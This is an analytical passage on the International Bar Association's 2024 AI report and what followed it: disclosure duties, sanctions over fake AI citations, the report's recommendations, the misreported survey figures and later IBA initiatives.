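In their 2026 article *AI, lawyers and law firms*, Anurag Bana and Mandou-Berranger of the IBA's own policy staff now write that it "remains uncertain" whether and to what extent lawyers should be open about their use of AI. Bana was in the group that reviewed the conduct rules. He and Mandou-Berranger note that lawyers choose their own methods and do not have to tell clients when they use a legal database. The duty in the summary is therefore better read as advice on good practice than as a description of what the rules required.

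At the launch, an audience member asked whether lawyers should be open with other lawyers about using AI, and the panel disagreed. Cohen thought that lawyers had to talk to their clients but did not have to tell an opponent how they had prepared for a negotiation, adding that this might be "the New York perspective". Pouget replied that if one side used AI without telling the other, and the other could not afford it, this would breach equality of arms, the principle that both sides should have a fair chance to present their case.

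Cohen's argument is stronger, at least for negotiations. A poorer party does not gain an AI tool by learning that its opponent has one, and lawyers do not normally have to reveal how many colleagues worked on a case. Pouget's concern supports giving poorer parties access to AI more than it supports disclosure.

Courts are different, because lawyers have a duty of candour towards them. Richman pointed out that some courts already required lawyers to certify whether they had used AI and whether a person had checked the result.

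### Changes since 2024

President Trump revoked the American executive order of 2023, which the IBA and CAIDP had called "sweeping", on 20 January 2025, four months after the report's launch. The EU's AI Act is still in force, and its bans on certain AI practices have applied since February 2025, but the EU has postponed the Act's duties for high-risk systems to December 2027 and August 2028, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). These include systems that help judges research and interpret the law, so some of the protection that the report's rule-of-law chapter calls for will come later than planned.

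Lawyers have also kept citing nonexistent cases, and the consequences can now be much heavier than in *Mata*. Law360's *Atty With False AI Citation Filings Ordered To Pay $39K* reports that a New York federal judge ended a case over false AI citations. In October 2026, the judge ordered the lawyer responsible to pay nearly $39,000 to the lawyers who had uncovered them.

A month later, the Supreme Court of Ohio indefinitely suspended a Cleveland lawyer who had cited four invented cases. When a federal court demanded copies, the lawyer sent 1,395 pages of other case law, according to Court News Ohio's *Attorney Suspended for Fake AI Cases, Other Ethics Violations* (2026). The suspension was also for neglecting clients, so the fake citations alone might not have led to it.

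How lawyers behave once someone finds the error still seems to matter a great deal. A judge in Delaware found that three lawyers had broken conduct rules over AI-generated authorities but imposed $3,000 sanctions on only two. The third had received the filing at the last minute but still took responsibility, according to Law360's *2 Attys Fined For AI Citation Errors But Local Counsel Spared*.

Bars disagree about whether such cases call for new rules. The Alabama State Bar says in its *artificial intelligence use best practices under existing professional conduct rules* that AI "does not create new ethical duties for lawyers", and lists nearly the same duties as the IBA's review. A New York City Bar Association committee prefers a national framework within the model rules, Law360 reported in August 2026 in *NYC Bar Committee Calls For Nationwide AI Rules Framework*.

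In August 2025, California's supreme court told the state bar to consider putting its AI guidance into the conduct rules. The proposed amendments state explicitly that lawyers must verify that every authority they cite to a court exists. They are not yet in force, and the State Bar of California's *Public Comment* page lists them as open for comment until 12 January 2027. State legislators have also been working on a bill that explicitly regulates lawyers' use of generative AI, according to Carolino (2026), in *California bill explicitly regulates attorneys’ generative AI use*.

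More detailed guidance can settle questions that a general duty leaves open. The IBA and CAIDP wrote only that it might be necessary to review billing practices. The New York State Bar Association has since told lawyers not to bill for time that AI saved them or for time spent learning a new tool, as Law360's *NY State Bar Says Attys Can't Bill Time Saved By AI* reported. In October 2026, the association's governing body also approved its *Legal Ethics Guidelines for Lawyers’ Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a 96-page document with a separate guideline on communication, disclosure and consent.

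Lawyers' existing duties may not be enough to govern the use of AI agents. Robert (2026), in *Florida Bar takes aim at agentic AI in new proposed guidelines*, reports that the Florida Bar, whose earlier guidance was among the IBA review's sources, has proposed that agents should never take depositions, negotiate claims or do anything that calls for a lawyer's own judgment. The proposal would forbid lawyers to delegate this work to AI, even if they checked it afterwards.

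The International Bar Association plans to hold a webinar on 15 December 2026, *Duty, default and damages*, whose topics include whether a lawyer could fall below the professional standard of care by failing to use AI.

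## Recommendations, reception and what the IBA did next

The IBA and CAIDP ended their executive summary with eight recommendations. They wrote that the IBA "will consider undertaking relevant actions" in these fields, which commits it to very little. No recommendation has a deadline, a budget or a person in charge. The heading describes them as recommendations for the IBA and its members, but nearly all are tasks for the IBA.

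### The eight recommendations

| Field | Recommendation | What the IBA might do |
|---|---|---|
| Small firms and training | Promote AI adoption, especially in smaller firms | Offer access to tools, training sessions and financial incentives |
| Small firms and training | Facilitate AI training | Develop or find courses on AI, its ethics and its practical use |
| Policies and changes to firms | Improve AI governance | Write guidelines on data, security, intellectual property and privacy, and encourage firms to adopt AI policies |
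| Policies and changes to firms | Support changes in structure and culture | Host discussions on fixed and value-based fees, and advise on hiring |
| Regulation | Encourage wide consultation | Press lawmakers to hear technical experts, industry, academics and others |
| Regulation | Promote consistent and coherent rules | Work with regulators, especially on cross-border problems |
| Ethics and cooperation | Update ethical guidelines | Add provisions on supervision, quality of work and disclosure, together with national bars |
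| Ethics and cooperation | Foster global collaboration | Help bars share what works and develop common standards |

The questionnaire is good evidence of a gap in AI use between large and small firms. It is less clear whether the IBA should try to close it, because the published results show who used AI but not whether it made their work better or cheaper. A sole practitioner who waited for better tools may have made a sensible choice. Cost is also only one of the possible reasons the IBA and CAIDP give for why firms used AI mostly for internal work. The others are distrust, the need for testing and a shortage of technical staff. Financial incentives would not fix those three problems, and it is unclear who would pay for the incentives.

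The case for training is stronger, because most of the interviewed firms required it and few of the others had a programme. The evidence also directly supports the recommendation on AI policies, since many firms that used AI apparently had none. A firm can also write a policy without buying anything. The advice on fees has much less evidence behind it, because it relies on what at most 15 larger firms expected to happen.

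Most representatives in the committee poll agreed that lawmakers should consult others before regulating AI, which few lawyers would probably dispute. The poll form listed academics, industry, technical experts and "others". Some respondents added consumers, end users or the general public, whom the recommendation mentions only after the word "perhaps". The IBA and CAIDP also wanted to promote the IBA as a key stakeholder.

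The poll directly supports the call for consistent and coherent rules, since both qualities scored well. But the same recommendation stresses "stable yet flexible" frameworks, and stability scored much lower.

The evidence for updating ethics rules is mixed. Richman's group found that bars were applying the same seven existing duties to AI, which could be a reason to keep the rules and explain them better. Richman seemed to lean that way at the launch, where he stressed education and said "we're not necessarily looking to change ethical rules", according to the IBA. The report nonetheless recommends specific provisions on AI, including disclosure obligations. A reasonable compromise would be to add new commentary on the existing principles, as the group had also suggested. The IBA could write it with national bars, which apparently find it difficult to deal with AI simply and effectively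 on their own.

The list omits contestability, although the IBA's "institutional view" was that it belonged at the centre of any AI regulation. This was the association's strongest opinion on AI law, and the executive summary leaves it out. The list also omits the impact assessments recommended in the chapter on the rule of law.

### Rotenberg and Cohen on competition

At the launch in Mexico City, two of the Task Force's leaders disagreed about how far markets could be trusted with AI. Cohen recalled that the internet had begun with many smaller companies competing, and said the American government now disliked how the industry had "coalesced into a handful of large companies". Cohen thought that having many different people compete was the way to get AI right.

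Rotenberg replied that the United States had largely left the internet alone, and that most governments had concluded that markets would not solve the problems of AI. When Cohen asked why not, Rotenberg said that Anthropic, OpenAI and Microsoft had all had big safety teams a year earlier, but that growing competition had since led the companies to dismantle most of them. That was too sweeping, because although OpenAI had broken up its team on long-term risks in May 2024, Anthropic still employed many safety researchers.

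Rotenberg still had the better argument. Competition tends to improve what customers can see and will pay for, such as speed and price. If a company saves money by testing its system less, much of the harm may fall on people who never bought the product, leaving customers little reason to switch. The internet was also an awkward example for Cohen, who had just described how competition there left a few companies dominant.

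Cohen and Richman disagreed less about regulation. An audience member asked whether governments should regulate before or after problems appear. Cohen wanted them to regulate beforehand and then measure the results, but doubted that they could, because governments are slow and AI changes fast. Cohen expected early rules to contain mistakes and thought lawmakers should treat them as work in progress. Richman added that legislators need not wait for general rules before dealing with a narrow problem, citing a New York bill on AI and the admissibility of evidence.

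### How "comprehensive" disappeared

The International Bar Association dated its press release 30 September 2024, eleven days after the launch. Its first key finding was that 48 per cent of respondents "support regulation around the use of AI in the profession". This was wrong because the 48 per cent had chosen comprehensive regulation, and the question was about AI in general, not lawyers' use of it. At least 94 per cent of respondents wanted some regulation, including those who chose moderate or light-touch regulation.

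The mistake had appeared by launch day in Global Legal Post's *Almost half of lawyers support regulation around use of AI*. The article has the same quotations from Arpón de Mendívil and Rotenberg as the release, so the IBA had probably given journalists much of the text in advance. It also attributes both the 48 per cent and the 43 per cent of firms with an AI policy to "respondents", as if the same people had answered both questions, although the figures came from separate surveys.

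Global Legal Post's *IBA endorses first international treaty on AI governance* repeated both errors in October. Dino (2024) wrote that month in the magazine Canadian Lawyer, in *International Bar Association releases report on AI's impact and ethical governance*, that almost half of those surveyed supported AI regulation. The poll's finding about awareness of AI rules changed even more as it was repeated.

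| Version | The 48 per cent | The 69 per cent |
|---|---|---|
| Committee poll | Chose comprehensive regulation of AI | Answered "no" when asked if they were aware of AI rules currently affecting their practice |
| International Bar Association press release | Support regulation of AI use in the profession | Were unaware of the extent to which AI regulation would affect their firms |
| Global Legal Post, October 2024 | Support regulation of AI use in the legal profession | "Needed to be made aware" of that extent |
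| Dino | "Almost half" support AI regulation | "Most" are not fully aware of its potential effects on their practice |

A "no" about current rules had become ignorance of future ones and, in one version, a request for help.

The International Bar Association's release also misstated the report's point about competition law. It said that firms could be accused of breaking that law by producing AI tools for their own use, which is not in itself anti-competitive. The report raised this risk for firms that refuse to sell such tools to others.

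The three articles and the release all omit the number of people polled, so readers could not have known that "almost half of lawyers" meant about 29 people. The Global Legal Post is a media partner of the IBA and publishes its daily conference magazine, so it is unlikely to question an IBA report closely. A blog post, *AI and the Legal Profession*, repeats one sentence of the release almost word for word. All of this coverage is summary, with no independent criticism or scholarly assessment of the methods.

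IBA staff later softened the report's finding on telling clients about AI. Bana (2025) repeated the executive summary's advice in an April 2025 slide presentation, *AI and Lawyers' Workplace*, but by 2026 Bana and Mandou-Berranger treated the extent of the duty to tell them as uncertain.

### Direct continuations

The IBA first followed up within weeks of the report, in October 2024, by formally endorsing the Council of Europe's convention on AI, human rights, democracy and the rule of law, the first legally binding international treaty on AI. Arpón de Mendívil urged lawyers and law societies to seek its rapid adoption, the Global Legal Post reported.

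The endorsement fits the recommendation on consistent regulation, because a treaty can bring national laws closer together. It fits CAIDP's aims even better, since Rotenberg had called the treaty "an excellent foundation" at the launch and hoped countries around the world would adopt it. None of the published poll questions mentions the treaty, so the endorsement probably came more from the IBA's leaders and CAIDP than from the survey.

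In July 2025 Lund's group opened a second round of surveys that looked beyond law firms, with separate questionnaires for judges, academics, in-house, public-sector and private-sector lawyers, and young and early-career lawyers (International Bar Association, *IBA working group launches Phase 2 of AI Impact Survey*, 2025). Each took less than ten minutes, and the deadline was 12 September. Participation was again voluntary, so this phase can fill the gap in coverage but doesn't remove the bias towards lawyers who are interested in AI.

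The group planned to present the results in Toronto on 3 November 2025. The programme entry, the International Bar Association's *AI's impact on the legal profession* (2025), reads more like an advertisement than a research summary. It promises AI applications "delivering immediate return on investment" and refers to a survey of more than 350 legal organisations without identifying it. This could be the phase 2 survey, but the figure is also close to the 333 respondents of 2024. Lesterhuis, co-founder of the AI vendor Saga, was one of the two session chairs. The programme listed this affiliation, which the 2024 report had not.

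The IBA does not appear to have published the phase 2 results. In June 2026 its AI page still linked to the questionnaire but listed no findings, and the survey's own page, *Artificial Intelligence Working Group*, has none either. The AI page also listed no separate report on legal education, another subject the group had left for later.

The same page lists two webinars from early 2025 on how lawyers can use language models in their daily work. These fit the recommendation on training, though it may not have prompted them. The page lists nothing like the tools or financial incentives that the IBA was going to consider for small firms.

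Richman's group has continued too, as a working group of the Bar Issues Commission. Its steering group now has 28 members, including 14 of the 16 people who worked on the 2024 review, according to the International Bar Association's *BIC Artificial Intelligence Working Group*. The new members include lawyers from Kenya and Zimbabwe. Members from bar associations take part as individual experts and do not speak for their bars.

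By May 2026 the group had extended its survey of guidance for lawyers around the world and was again looking for what the rules have in common. According to the International Bar Association's *Artificial intelligence* (2026), it was due to present this work to bar leaders that month, in a session to help bars plan their own response. If the wider survey covers more civil-law countries, as Richman promised at the launch, it would fix a weakness of the first one.

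The group's results were on the programme again in Copenhagen on 5 October. The IBA's *Artificial intelligence and professional ethics* (2026) announced a report for 2026, with recommendations for more commentary on the IBA's conduct principles and guidance for bars considering changes to their own rules. As of early December, the IBA does not appear to have published it. The IBA's council approved the commentary on technological competence in May 2024, before *The Future is Now* was published, so that commentary did not result from the report.

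### Later IBA work on the same subject

Other parts of the IBA have worked on AI but have not continued the 2024 study. In 2025, its Global Employment Institute published a report on AI, robotics and work. The report, which concerns workers in general, called for an adaptable legal framework and updated employment laws, according to So (2025), in *International Bar Association study highlights the need for an artificial intelligence-focused legal framework*.

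The IBA has also kept ranking the profession's problems, with varying results. In the Future of Legal Services Commission's 2025 survey, change management and AI training replaced attracting talent as the top short-term priority, the Global Legal Post reported. But the IBA's Legal Agenda for the same year ranked the rule of law first. The agenda's first edition, in 2023, had ranked AI first and the rule of law seventh, according to the Law Society of Ireland's *Rule of law becomes top concern for lawyers* (2026). AI returned to first place in November 2026, in the *IBA Legal Agenda 2026*.

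These rankings don't necessarily conflict. A managing partner may put AI training at the top of this year's list and still think that threats to judges matter more. A fall in rank also doesn't mean that people care less about an issue. Jaime Carey, the IBA's immediate past president, similarly warned against reading the 2026 agenda as a demotion of the rule of law.

In a November 2026 discussion, Alan Mason, global managing partner of the law firm Freshfields, said the firm would not compete with big technology companies on models and was considering how to sell access to its data. It was developing AI workflows with partners, but Mason thought these mattered little by themselves because another firm or technology company would soon build the same thing or something better. The firm's main concern was getting its people to use AI, according to the International Bar Association's *LPD Showcase*.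 "The Future is Now" claims that firms gain a significant advantage by building their own AI tools. If Mason is right, refusing to sell a tool would protect that advantage only briefly, which weakens the concern about competition raised in the report.

The largest new project is the IBA Artificial Intelligence Institute, which Carey and the current president, Visco, set up in June 2026. The institute is meant to bring legal expertise into international work on AI governance and to support regions with less say in it, according to the International Bar Association's *IBA launches its Artificial Intelligence Institute to advance responsible AI governance*. These aims overlap with the recommendation to promote lawyers as stakeholders in regulation but have little to do with how a small firm should use AI. The institute's first director, Farzana Dudhwala, previously led AI policy and governance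 work at Meta and worked on AI for the British government, The Mainstream reported.

Dudhwala spent the first months asking AI companies, governments and regulators what would count as evidence of what an AI agent did, whether that evidence would stand up to challenge in court, and whether the law on people who act for others can apply to machines that do the same. Nicklas Lundblad, founder of the Pharos Futures Research Group, argued at the Copenhagen conference that today's agents have no real agency and only carry out human intentions, so humans remain the actors. Global Legal Post's *Daily News* (2026) covered the session.

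Lundblad also described a problem that the 2024 report did not foresee. Many institutions work only because using them takes a person's time and attention. A queue stops working if anyone can send 200 AI agents to stand in it, and a government department could receive endless appeals. The IBA argued in 2024 that people must be able to contest automated decisions. If agents make this almost effortless, governments will also have to find a way to hear all the challenges.
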